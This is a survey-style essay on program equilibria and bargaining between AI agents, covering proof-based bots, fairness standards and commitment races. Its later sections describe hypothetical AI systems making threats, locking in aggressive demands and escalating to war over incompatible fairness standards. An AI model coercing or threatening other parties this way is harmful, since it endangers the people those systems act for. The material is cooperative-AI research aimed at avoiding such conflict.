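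It isn't known whether a length-limited PrudentBot cooperates with its own copy, even when the limit is very large. A proof that a search of length *k* fails may itself be longer than *k*. Duclaux and colleagues study a PrudentBot that uses one limit for both of its checks and faces opponents with the same limit. The outcome against itself, DupocBot or CIMCIC is either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, depending on an unsolved question about the length of proofs that a search fails. Barasz and colleagues had expected all their theorems to carry over to limited searches with the right parameters. Critch and colleagues were more cautious, and the cases that Duclaux and colleagues leave open support their caution.

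### A fixed proof system and machine-checked outcomes

Earlier work on length-limited programs assumed a proof system with certain properties but didn't specify one. Duclaux and colleagues define one, called S. It consists of Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for each action, and an axiom that one of these symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

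S treats the two actions symmetrically, so swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Swapping the actions throughout two programs, including in the statements they try to prove, also swaps the actions they play against each other.

Duclaux and colleagues use this to settle what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot with the same limit, which Critch and colleagues had listed as an open problem. Exchanging the actions turns each program into the other, so the two must play opposite actions. Either DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects, or the reverse. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be DupocBot that defects. CupodBot cooperates because it finds no proof of this within its limit. The payoffs in the running example are:

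| Pairing | Payoffs | Limits for which this holds |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot and DupocBot | 3, 3 | All large enough limits |
| CupodBot and CupodBot | 1, 1 | All large enough limits |
| DupocBot and CupodBot | 4, 0 | Every common limit |

The result in the last row depends on the symmetry of S. The argument would fail in a system that made proofs about one action shorter than proofs about the other, and Duclaux and colleagues claim the result only for S. The choice of proof system could therefore matter for some pairs of programs, although nobody has shown that it changes this outcome.

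The same result shows why the authors must agree on what the action labels mean. Suppose both write DupocBot, but the second author has the labels backwards, so that what her program calls "cooperate" is really defecting. She has in effect submitted CupodBot. Her program cooperates, the other defects, and she gets 0. Even with the right proof system and a generous limit, she would lose the protection that DupocBot is supposed to give. She couldn't detect the mistake from the proofs, since these programs never refer to payoffs.

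Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean 4, a language in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. They covered all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program's pairing with itself. They settled 69 and showed that the other nine depend on the unsolved question about proof lengths. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, but this doesn't affect whether the proofs are valid, because the kernel checks them. Readers still have to judge whether the ten basic definitions, which cover such things as proof length and how programs run, describe the intended game. The Lean work proves what the programs' searches would find without running them, which would take far too long.

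This checking is useful because even experts misjudge short programs like these, so authors who agree on a rule may all be wrong about what it does. Critch and colleagues had stated that a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection, would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a large enough limit, it defects against every program. The statement "if I cooperate, you defect" is automatically true if DIMCID doesn't cooperate. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore also prove the condition that makes it defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

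### Running the other program instead

Programs that simulate each other avoid the choice of axioms, but the chain of simulations still has to stop. If both authors use Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot and set ε to zero, neither program finishes. Both programs finish if either author chooses a positive value, so the authors don't have to decide who will do it.

ε also has an upper limit. With the payoffs used here, a player who always defects against this program averages 1 + 3ε points, which exceeds the 3 points from mutual cooperation if ε is above 2/3. Any two values up to 2/3 are compatible as long as at least one is positive, so the players have almost nothing to negotiate.

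A simulating program can cooperate with one that searches for proofs. Suppose the ε-grounded FairBot meets DupocBot. DupocBot cooperates if it can prove that the ε-grounded FairBot does, and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates if DupocBot does, because it copies the move it simulates. So if DupocBot can prove that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, then the ε-grounded FairBot does cooperate. This is the conditional that Löb's theorem needs, and it follows that both programs cooperate.

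PrudentBot is harder to satisfy, because the ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates even with a program that always defects. Oesterheld therefore lets PrudentBot accept opponents that defect against such a program with at least a chosen probability. If ε is 10%, PrudentBot accepts the ε-grounded FairBot only if the required probability is at most 90%. If it requires 95%, PrudentBot defects and gets 1.3 on average, while the ε-grounded FairBot gets 0.9. Two programmers who both want to cooperate may fail to do so because they chose incompatible values for ε and the required probability.

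Getting the simulations to stop is harder with more players. In a three-player version where each program simulates both of the others, one simulation can start two more, each of which can start another two. If ε is below one half, the number of simulations tends to grow, and the process may never end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* solves this by having each program work out its own "time step" and then control the random numbers that the simulated programs receive, so that they are always on earlier steps and the chain must eventually reach the first. With shared random numbers, this method achieves everything in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, but the players also need a common way of reading time steps from those numbers.

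Researchers disagree about whether simulating an opponent or proving things about it takes less computation. Oesterheld has argued that simulation does. Critch and colleagues reply that a well-designed proof search could be more efficient, because it can first try the hypotheses that resolve loops of mutual reasoning.

### Which outcome counts as cooperation

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a proof that the other player will cooperate also settles what cooperating means, because only one action goes by that name. Now suppose there are two ways to cooperate, X and Y. Player 1 prefers that both play X, and player 2 prefers that both play Y:

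| | Player 2 plays X | Player 2 plays Y | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays X | 3.5, 1.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 plays Y | 0, 0 | 1.5, 3.5 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is still each player's best action whatever the other does, and both players still prefer either form of matched cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose player 1's program plays X if it can prove that the other program will cooperate, whether by playing X or Y, and player 2's program plays Y on the same condition. By Löb's theorem, each program correctly proves that the other will cooperate. Player 1's program then plays X and player 2's plays Y, so both players get 0, which is less than they would have got with programs that always defect.

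The players can avoid this by naming the outcome in the condition. If each program plays X only when it finds a proof that the other plays X, they reach X, and the same works for Y. But if player 1 insists on X and player 2 insists on Y, neither program finds the proof it needs, and both defect.

Programs that accept either outcome can fail too. Suppose player 1's program first looks for a proof that the other program plays X, and plays X if it finds one. Otherwise it looks for a proof that the other program plays Y, and plays Y if it finds one. If both searches fail, it defects. Player 2's program does the same but checks Y first. Both programs search without limit in Peano Arithmetic.

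Player 2's program plays X only after its search for a proof about Y has failed. A proof that it plays X would therefore have to show that a search in Peano Arithmetic fails, which Peano Arithmetic can't prove. So player 1's program never finds a proof that the other plays X, and never plays X itself. For the same reason, player 2's program never plays Y. Player 1's program would play Y only if it found a proof that player 2's program plays Y, which is false. Likewise, player 2's program never plays X. Both defect and get 1 each, although each player was willing to accept either outcome. The same thing happens if each program checks the other player's favourite first.

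If both programs check X first, they reach X, and if both check Y first, they reach Y. The order of the checks therefore decides who gets 3.5 and who gets 1.5, so the programmers have to agree on it before they submit their programs. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining problem, and that their theory offers no way to resolve it.

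## Agreeing on a split and on a standard of fairness

Proof search can establish that an opponent will play X, but the programmer still has to decide how much to ask for. The simplest model of that decision is the demand game, which Nash used to study bargaining in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). Two players have 100 units to divide, and each names a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what it asked for and any remainder is wasted. If they add up to more, both get nothing.

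Every exact division of the 100 is an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 demands 70 and player 2 demands 30. If player 1 demanded more, the demands would total more than 100 and it would get nothing. If it demanded less, it would get less. The same reasoning applies to player 2 and to any other exact division, such as 50 and 50 or 99 and 1.

Some equilibria are wasteful. If both players demand 100, neither can gain by changing its demand alone, because the other's demand leaves nothing to claim. In another, each player demands 30 with probability 3/7 and 70 with probability 4/7. Either demand then earns 30 on average, so neither player has a reason to change, but about a third of the time both demand 70 and get nothing.

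### Nash's smoothing argument

Nash tried to reduce these equilibria to one by making the players slightly unsure about what is feasible. In this smoothed game, demands that add up to 100 or less always succeed, and the probability of success falls quickly towards zero as the total rises above 100. Each player wants to maximise its demand multiplied by the probability of success.

Suppose that demanding one more unit adds a 2% risk of failure, whichever player demands it. A player already demanding 70 would gain 1 unit but lose an average of 1.4 units (2% of 70) to the added risk, so it should ask for less. A player demanding 30 would lose an average of only 0.6 units, so it should ask for more. The gain and the expected loss balance for both players only when each demands about 50.

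In games where the players value things differently, the same reasoning leads to the feasible outcome with the largest product of gains, which economists call the Nash bargaining solution. The pair of demands that maximises *demand 1 × demand 2 × probability of success* is an equilibrium. With player 2's demand fixed, maximising this expression also maximises player 1's expected payoff, so player 1 has no reason to change its demand, and the same is true of player 2. As the uncertainty shrinks, this equilibrium approaches the Nash bargaining solution.

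The argument depends on how the probability of success falls as the total demanded rises. If it fell in a straight line, from 1 at a total of 100 to 0 at a total of 101, then 70 and 30 would still be an equilibrium, because either player would lose more on average than they gained by demanding more. The same would be true of every other exact division that gives both players at least 1 unit. The probability has to fall slowly at first to rule out these equilibria.

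Duman and Trockel (2020), in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, found a more general problem. Earlier proofs had assumed symmetric uncertainty, so Duman and Trockel let the same pair of demands carry different risks for the two players. If player 2 puts the chance of success at 84% when player 1 puts it at 93%, and the same pattern holds for other demands, the stable division is 70 and 30. They prove that every efficient division in which both players get something is stable under exactly one such pattern, so in their view the equal division is special only because it is symmetric.

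The demands either succeed or fail for both players at once, so two players with the same information should agree on the probability of success, which restores the split of 50 and 50. This requires a common estimate of what is feasible, and each player has to expect the other to reason from it. They may not need to send any messages, but only because they already share a model that includes the agreement.

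The textbook writers Luce and Raiffa, whom Duman and Trockel quote, called the smoothing argument ingenious and sound but added, "we fail to see why it is relevant". Schelling argued in *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games* (1959) that rational expectations can't justify a symmetric solution. If player 2 firmly expects player 1 to demand 70, player 2 can rationally demand 30, since that is its best reply.

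### Three standards of fairness

Three common bargaining solutions give different answers to the same problem. Suppose two players share a machine for 12 hours. Player 1 gains 1 point per hour. Player 2 gains half a point per hour and can use at most 10 hours. If u1 and u2 are their points, the feasible outcomes satisfy u1 + 2·u2 ≤ 12 and u2 ≤ 5. The disagreement point, which is what they get if they fail to agree, is (0, 0).

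The Nash solution maximises the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point. If the players use all 12 hours, u1 is 12 − 2·u2, so the product is u2(12 − 2·u2). This is largest when u2 is 3, which gives (6, 3).

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most it could gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Player 1 could gain at most 12 and player 2 at most 5, so a fraction *t* gives them 12*t* and 5*t*. The machine's time runs out when 12*t* + 10*t* = 12, so *t* is 6/11 and the outcome is about (6.55, 2.73). The philosopher David Gauthier based a theory of morality on a closely related standard.

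The egalitarian solution gives both players the same gain and makes it as large as possible. If both get *u*, then 3*u* = 12, which gives (4, 4).

| Standard | Points for players 1 and 2 | Hours for players 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 6, 3 | 6, 6 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.55, 2.73 | 6.55, 5.45 |
| Egalitarian | 4, 4 | 4, 8 |

All three outcomes are efficient, and all three rules treat the players alike in the sense that swapping their positions swaps their payoffs. The rules differ on other properties that people might want.

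The egalitarian solution requires a way to compare one player's points with the other's. If player 2 doubled the number of points it assigns to each outcome, the egalitarian division would change from 4 and 8 hours to 6 hours each, while the other two solutions would give the same divisions as before. Someone who thinks such comparisons are meaningless will therefore reject the egalitarian solution.

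The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution depends on options that nobody proposes to use. If player 2 could use all 12 hours instead of 10, this solution would give each player 6 hours, even though neither standard would give player 2 close to 10. The Nash solution doesn't change in such cases. It is the only solution that is efficient, treats the players alike, doesn't depend on the scales used to measure their utilities, and stays the same when options other than the one it selects are removed.

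However, having more options can make a player worse off under the Nash solution. If player 1 could use at most 4 hours, the Nash solution would be (4, 4). Lifting that limit lowers player 2's payoff by a point. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution prevents such losses only when the most each player could gain stays the same. Here, lifting the limit changes that maximum, and player 2's payoff falls from about 4.29 to 2.73. Under the egalitarian solution, it stays at 4.

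For Bastianello and LiCalzi (2018), the product also matters because it can represent the probability that bargaining succeeds. For example, if each player independently accepts a proposal with a probability proportional to their payoff from it, the proposal with the largest product is the one both are most likely to accept. But the same framework yields the egalitarian solution under different assumptions, so choosing a standard means choosing assumptions about acceptance.

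### When the players use different standards

Suppose the two players sharing the machine play a demand game, and each demands what its own standard of fairness assigns to it. The table shows their payoffs.

| | Player 2 uses Nash (asks for 3) | Player 2 uses Kalai–Smorodinsky (asks for 2.73) | Player 2 uses egalitarian (asks for 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 uses Nash (asks for 6) | 6, 3 | 6, 2.73 | 0, 0 |
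| Player 1 uses Kalai–Smorodinsky (asks for 6.55) | 0, 0 | 6.55, 2.73 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 uses egalitarian (asks for 4) | 4, 3 | 4, 2.73 | 4, 4 |

If player 1 uses the Nash solution and player 2 the egalitarian one, their demands add up to 6 + 8 = 14 hours and they get nothing. The demands clash whenever each player's own standard gives that player more than the other's standard would. Even a small difference is enough, such as the gap of about half an hour between the Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash solutions. If each player's own standard gives that player less, the demands are compatible but some machine time goes unused.

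This can happen even if neither player is greedy or dishonest, since each standard is impartial. But player 1 does best under Kalai–Smorodinsky and player 2 under the egalitarian solution, so each has a motive to find the standard that favours it persuasive. The players then have to bargain over standards instead of hours.

They may also disagree about the disagreement point. If player 2 could make player 1 lose 2 points whenever talks failed, that point would become (−2, 0) and the Nash solution would move from (6, 3) to (5, 3.5). In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor points out that such rules reward players for inventing ways to hurt each other. Under the rule the essay examines, a player who gains a harmful option that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid can demand $500 not to use it. Diffractor tentatively suggests counting only fallbacks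 that form an equilibrium, so that each player would want to carry out its part if talks failed. But a game can have many such fallbacks, and Diffractor offers no way to choose among them.

The players could instead let a procedure decide between their standards. Van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, studied a game in which each player picks a bargaining solution and demands what it prescribes. If the demands can't both be met, the players discard every outcome that gives either player more than that player just demanded, then apply their solutions to the remaining outcomes.

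On the machine, if player 1 picks Kalai–Smorodinsky and player 2 picks Nash, player 1 demands 6.55, then 6.26, then 6.13, approaching 6, while player 2 demands 3 every time. Discarding outcomes lowers the most that player 2 could gain, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution keeps changing. The Nash solution stays the same because it doesn't depend on the discarded outcomes. Van Damme proved that, among the solutions he allows, only the Nash solution is an equilibrium choice in every bargaining problem. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, obtained a similar result for a different game, which allows every bargaining solution and any number of players.

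These results favour the Nash solution only if the players have accepted the procedure. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1997) describes a different procedure under which only the egalitarian solution is an equilibrium choice in every problem. *Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program* (Serrano, 2020), a survey, lists many more cases in which the standard of fairness depends on the procedure. For example, a version of the demand game with fixed probabilities of breakdown leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

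The survey also covers models in which players learn from experience and occasionally make mistakes. The population ends up at the Nash solution if the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on the player's last payoff, and at the egalitarian solution in a model where it does. A shared history can therefore settle which standard of fairness players use, but players with different histories may bring different standards to the negotiation.

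### Normative disagreement between learning agents

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) tests what happens when artificial agents learn different standards of fairness. The motivating case is companies that train negotiating systems separately and deploy them without first agreeing on how to share the gains. The paper uses "normative disagreement" to mean that the agents' training reflects inconsistent welfare functions, which are formulas for ranking outcomes by how good they are for the players as a group.

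Their simplest example is a game in which both players want to match but have different favourites. One match gives them payoffs of (4, 1), the other gives (2, 2), and a mismatch gives both nothing. The first match has the larger total payoff, and the second is better for the worse-off player. A fair coin toss between the two matches gives (3, 1.5) on average, which has the largest product of payoffs. In a symmetric version, with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), every impartial welfare function recommends the coin toss.

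In a more complicated game, two agents move around a grid and collect coins. They can collect a "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and one agent benefits more from it than the other. Only the agent of the matching colour can collect a "disagreement coin". The agents maximise their total reward by always taking the cooperation coin. Under an inequity-averse welfare function, which subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards, the disadvantaged agent can also take some disagreement coins.

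Stastny and colleagues trained agents to cooperate according to one of these welfare functions and to punish partners who deviated. They then paired agents from separate training runs. A score of 1 means the pair did as well as possible under at least one of the two functions, and 0 means cooperation failed.

| | Second agent: total reward | Second agent: inequity-averse | Second agent: accepts either |
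|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: total reward | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| First agent: inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| First agent: accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

One mismatched pairing scored 0.12 and the reverse pairing scored 0.92. The likely reason is the same as in the machine example, where a mismatch is disastrous only if each side's standard favours itself. The low score also arose because the agents sometimes mistook a partner's attempt to follow a different impartial standard for defection and punished it.

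The agents that accept either standard start with one. If the partner seems to be following the other, they choose again at random. They punish only behaviour that fits neither standard. Making one agent flexible raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible. But a flexible agent that meets a stubborn one ends up following the stubborn agent's standard, so each developer would prefer the other side's agent to be the flexible one.

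These agents were small networks that knew each other's rewards exactly and chose from standards the researchers had supplied, so their scores don't show how a current language model would negotiate. Stastny and colleagues suggested that later agents might deliberate together about the axioms behind different bargaining solutions, which language models can at least attempt. Jesse Clifton, a coauthor of the paper, later studied safe Pareto improvements, which limit the harm from a disagreement without resolving it.

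### Rejecting unfair demands some of the time

A player can also respond to the other's demand in a way that discourages exaggeration but leaves room for honest disagreement. Suppose player 1 demands 60 of the 100 units, and player 2 thinks that player 1 deserves only 40. Player 2 can accept with a probability just under two thirds, so that player 1 gets slightly less on average than the 40 it would have got by asking for 40. This removes the incentive to exaggerate that always accepting would create. The players also still reach a deal most of the time, whereas always refusing would leave both with nothing.

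Yudkowsky's general principle in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* is that a player should accept less than its fair share only if the other player also gets less than theirs. In his example, one side considers (12, 12) fair, the other considers (11, 13) fair, and both get 8 without a deal. They can settle on (10, 11), which each side considers worse than fair for both. Neither side gains by holding its view, and both do better than they would without a deal.

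If player 2 always considers 40 to be player 1's fair share, the random version of this policy gives the following averages. The acceptance probabilities are upper limits, and player 2 would choose values slightly below them.

| Player 1's demand | Chance that player 2 accepts | Player 1's average | Player 2's average | Average waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| 45 | 89% | 40 | 48.9 | 11.1 |
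| 60 | 67% | 40 | 26.7 | 33.3 |
| 90 | 44% | 40 | 4.4 | 55.6 |

In the demand game, the players would lose everything by disagreeing over 5 units, whereas here they lose about 11 units on average. But player 2 bears almost all of that loss. If player 1 sincerely believes that it deserves 60 and won't ask for less, player 2's average drops from 60 to 26.7, while player 1's barely changes. Player 2 could accept less often so that player 1 loses more by making the demand, but that would lower player 2's own average further.

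Player 2 also has to commit to the policy in advance, because once player 1 has demanded 60, player 2 would do better to take the remaining 40 than to reject and get nothing. The policy deters player 1 only if player 1 knows about it and believes player 2 will carry it out. Player 1 might meanwhile have committed to demanding 60, and this conflict takes a different form when the agents can read each other.

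The policy can fail if player 1 has other options. Suppose that after a rejection player 1 can make the same demand to a second partner who uses the same policy. Player 1's average from demanding 60 then rises to about 53, so the demand becomes worthwhile. Yudkowsky therefore says that a player must consider the other side's alternatives when deciding how much to penalise a demand.

More fundamentally, the policy works just as well for a player with an extreme standard. If player 2 thought that player 1 deserved only 10, it could accept a demand for 60 with a probability just under one sixth, and player 1 could do no better than to ask for 10. Either player can use such a policy to protect any standard, so the policy does not determine which standard they should use. Yudkowsky acknowledges this by assuming a "magical" definition of the fair outcome.

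*Cooperative Oracles*, an essay from 2017, analyzes the case where both players use a policy of this kind. Each player has a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited, and the players choose an efficient outcome from those in both sets. The essay proves that such an outcome always exists under certain conditions on the sets. In its example, a player gains 2 if the other cooperates and loses 1 by cooperating itself, so each player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. Each player thinks it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. For each unit that its own payoff falls below 1.1, it lowers the most it will let the other have by 0.1.

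The best outcome that both will accept gives each player about 0.77. They lose almost a quarter of the gains from cooperation, but in a demand game their claims would clash and they would get nothing.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Stuart Armstrong proposed dropping the penalty, so that each player gets what the other considers fair for it. Here that would give both players 0.8, which is better for both. Another commenter objected that a player's payoff would no longer depend on what it allowed the other to have, so a spiteful player could cut the other's share without reducing its own. With a small penalty, cutting the other's share would also lower the player's own payoff. The smaller the penalty, the closer the players come to Armstrong's outcome, though they still lose something unless their standards agree.

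### General theories of equilibrium selection

In a 1988 book, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to remove the choice of standard by proposing a theory meant to single out one equilibrium in every finite game. One of its ideas is *risk dominance*, which favours equilibria that players would lose a lot by leaving.

Suppose the players sharing the machine can only make the demands that lead to (6, 3) or (4, 4). At (6, 3), player 1 would lose 2 points by switching to its other demand and player 2 would lose 3, so the product of their losses is 6. At (4, 4), player 1 would lose 4 and player 2 would lose 1, so the product is 4. Risk dominance therefore selects (6, 3), as the Nash solution does. But in the matching game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), both products are 4, so risk dominance doesn't decide between them.

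Norde, Potters and colleagues (1996), in *Equilibrium Selection and Consistency*, proved that no theory can select among equilibria while meeting three conditions that each look reasonable:

- In a game with one player, the theory tells that player to maximise its payoff.
- If some players are certain to follow the theory's recommendation, the theory recommends the same strategies as before to the others in the smaller game that remains.
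- The theory recommends something in every game.

The second condition, consistency, causes the problem. Suppose a theory rules out some equilibrium of a two-player game. Now imagine a larger game with extra players and only one equilibrium. If the extra players follow that equilibrium, the original game remains, with the two original players at the equilibrium the theory ruled out. The theory has to recommend the larger game's only equilibrium, so consistency forces it to accept the one it ruled out.

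The theorem covers several kinds of games, including finite games in which players may randomise. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) cites it and calls equilibrium selection "an unsolved and arguably unsolvable problem". That claim is stronger than the theorem, because a theorist can give up consistency and let the recommendation depend on features of the whole game. A player who relies on such a theory still needs the other player to use the same one.

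## Incompatible demands between agents that can read each other

A policy of rejecting unfair demands some of the time deters them only if the other side learns of the policy before choosing its demand. If both sides commit before seeing the other's commitment, their demands can clash. This can happen even when each side submits a program that reads the other's, because each side chooses its program before either program reads the other.

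### The Scheduling Game

DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate the problem with two people whose AI assistants arrange a meeting. The people meet only if both assistants choose the same slot.

| | Player 2: slot 1 | Player 2: slot 2 | Player 2: slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose each player considers two programs. Player 2's firm program is "always slot 2". Its yielding program chooses slot 1 if the other program's text is exactly "always slot 1", and otherwise chooses slot 2. Player 1 has the mirror images of these. The programs produce the following payoffs:

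| | Player 2 is firm | Player 2 is yielding |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 is firm | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Player 1 is yielding | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

The yielding program requests its author's favourite slot and gives way only to a program that can't move, so two yielding programs also clash.

Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 will submit the yielding program with probability *q* and the firm one otherwise. The firm program earns player 1 an average of 3*q*. No other program can earn more than 1, because player 2's yielding program gives up slot 2 only if the text of player 1's program is exactly "always slot 1". Player 1 can guarantee 1 by always choosing slot 2, so the firm program is better if *q* is above 1/3. If player 2 has similar beliefs, both submit firm programs and both get 0.

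Both players could have submitted programs that adapt to a firm opponent, but they chose not to because an opponent that can yield does so only against a program that can't adapt.

DiGiovanni and colleagues call this result a subjective equilibrium. Each player's program maximises that player's expected payoff given their beliefs about which program the other will submit, and those beliefs may be wrong. Two firm programs are not a Nash equilibrium, since either player would get 1 instead of 0 if only they switched to the yielding program.

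Subjective equilibrium is a weak requirement because suitable beliefs can justify a wide range of programs. The example shows that rational players with conditional programs can clash, but it doesn't show how often they would. That depends on what the players believe and how they came to believe it.

### What agents can do before they bargain

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) covers the period in which these beliefs form. In the model, two AI agents, Alice and Bob, contest some resource. Their interaction has two phases, separated by a time T, the first moment at which each knows which single program the other has committed to.

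After T, the programs bargain. Each reports its demands and what it will do if bargaining fails, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. The programs can be conditional, so Alice's might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually accept, and otherwise insist on at least half.

Before T, each agent can do three kinds of things:

- It can make a partial commitment, which restricts the program it will later choose. For example, it might commit to never accepting less than half, or hand its remaining decisions to a successor with known goals.
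- It can open or close a channel of information, such as a trusted server, through which it would learn what the other has committed to.
- It can prepare, by thinking about strategy or by developing better ways to make and verify commitments.

An agent might close a channel to protect itself from pressure. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet credibly commit to it. Bob might use the delay to commit to a high demand, hoping she'll see it and adjust. If Alice shows that she can't receive the news, Bob loses that reason to commit. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky, because Bob might close his channel too.

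Unlike the usual theory of program games, the model allows agents to commit at different times, in stages and with changing abilities. It also doesn't assume that they have accurate beliefs about each other or reach an equilibrium. It still assumes that all commitments are fully credible, that neither agent has private information and that only two agents interact. The model is qualitative, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a clash is, but it can be used to examine why Alice and Bob wouldn't simply avoid one.

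### Looking before committing

Bob could read Alice's program before choosing his own and then make a demand compatible with hers. But if he looks first, he is probably planning to adapt, which is evidence that he will give in to a high demand. Alice can anticipate this, so she has a reason to include a clause that demands more if Bob looked before committing.

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units, and both get nothing if their demands are incompatible. Bob expects Alice's program to demand 80 from anyone who has read it, so reading it would leave him with 20. If he instead commits to demanding 50 without reading it, he gets 50 if her program accepts and 0 if it doesn't. Not reading it gives Bob a higher expected payoff if he thinks the chance of acceptance is above 40%.

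If Alice can't write a clause of this kind, she can watch the server and commit to a high demand once Bob has used it. Either tactic is risky for her too, because Bob may look and still insist on 50, and her demand for 80 then leaves both with nothing.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, a 2023 essay, distinguishes two senses of "optimal". A strategy is optimal *ex post* if it turns out better than the alternatives, and optimal *ex ante* if it is best given what the agent knows when choosing. Some deal would always have been better for both sides than a costly conflict, but a strategy that risks conflict can still be optimal ex ante. The essay predicts that fair demands will be more common than aggressive ones, because more kinds of agents will accept them. It disputes only the claim that intelligence guarantees agreement.

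### Commitment races

If an agent gains by committing before it learns what the other has done, both agents have a reason to commit early. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this as a race between agents that care only about consequences. Such agents make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to threats they find credible. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once, they crash.

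An agent can win the race without acting first, because the outcome depends on which agent adapts to what it has learned about the other. If Bob predicts on Monday that Alice will make an aggressive commitment on Tuesday, and he gives in to it in advance, Alice wins even though she acted later.

The main danger is that agents commit before they have thought enough. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies. One thinks that demanding more than the Nash solution is bullying, while the other thinks that demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is. Years later they meet and end up at war. In the previous section's example of two players sharing a machine, the same two standards could conflict over about half an hour of machine time.

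One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo replied that AI systems could make more extreme commitments by altering their own code, could make their commitments more credible, and might have less reason to worry about their reputation. He held these claims loosely and wasn't certain the problem was big.

The April 2025 essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* first claimed that an agent could resist this kind of influence by not simulating the other agent before making its own commitment. Its author then found a potentially fatal flaw and narrowed the claim, arguing only that a slight conflict between the agents' commitments need not escalate into a disaster.

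Delaying when commitments bind could also help. Each agent would announce a commitment, wait for a fixed period, and then confirm or withdraw it based on what the others had done. But agents might then race to influence each other's final decisions, and someone would have to make them accept the delay.

### Programs that lower their demands

Bob could instead commit without looking, but to a program that makes the adjustment for him. It might demand 60 and fall back to 30 if this clashes with Alice's demand. Alice then has a reason to write a program that demands 70 from any opponent that backs down this way. If Bob expects this, he may prefer a rigid demand for 50, which gets him more than 30 if Alice's program accepts it and nothing if it doesn't.

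Moving the adjustment inside the program doesn't remove the problem, because a program that accommodates high demands gives others a reason to make them. Renegotiation programs avoid this weakness because they adjust only if the other side hasn't raised its demand in response.

A program could also punish high demands by sometimes rejecting them, like the policy in the previous section. But if Bob has already locked in a high demand without considering Alice's policy, rejecting it doesn't deter him, and Alice bears most of the loss.

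*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* argues that such a policy avoids conflict only if the other agent uses it too or chooses the best reply to it. Alice has no guarantee that Bob will do either. She refused to adapt her policy to his because she didn't want him to exploit her, and he may have refused to adapt his for the same reason.

Agents may even decline a procedure that would limit the damage. In the essay's example, an AI called Friendly proposes that both sides concede step by step until they reach a deal somewhat worse than an efficient one. The steps are designed so that neither side gains by exaggerating. The other AI, Clippy, is confident that Friendly will otherwise back down without a fight. If Clippy joins, Friendly no longer fears a costly conflict and may make a bolder opening demand, so Clippy opts out. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand if Clippy joins,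 but Clippy would then have to verify what Friendly would have demanded otherwise, which is harder than verifying an ordinary commitment.

### Relying on similar reasoning

Alice and Bob could perhaps make compatible demands without either adapting to the other. If they reason in the same way about the same problem, they will reach corresponding conclusions. Some decision theories allow Alice to treat her choice as determining Bob's, or as evidence about it. She could then choose a fair demand and infer that Bob is doing the same. Since neither has adapted to the other, neither has shown a weakness to exploit.

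This requires more than a shared decision theory. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* points out that two agents with the same theory may still model the problem differently, notice different evidence about each other, or use different approximations when exact calculation is too hard. They may also have access to different facts when they commit. Any of these differences can weaken the connection between their choices.

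Capable agents may plausibly converge on the best method for a physical problem, such as building a bridge, but they may not converge on one method of bargaining, because how well a method works depends on the other bargainers. Firmness works well against agents that yield but badly against other firm agents, so agents with different histories could each learn a different method that worked well for them. They may also have to commit before they are capable enough to find the best method.

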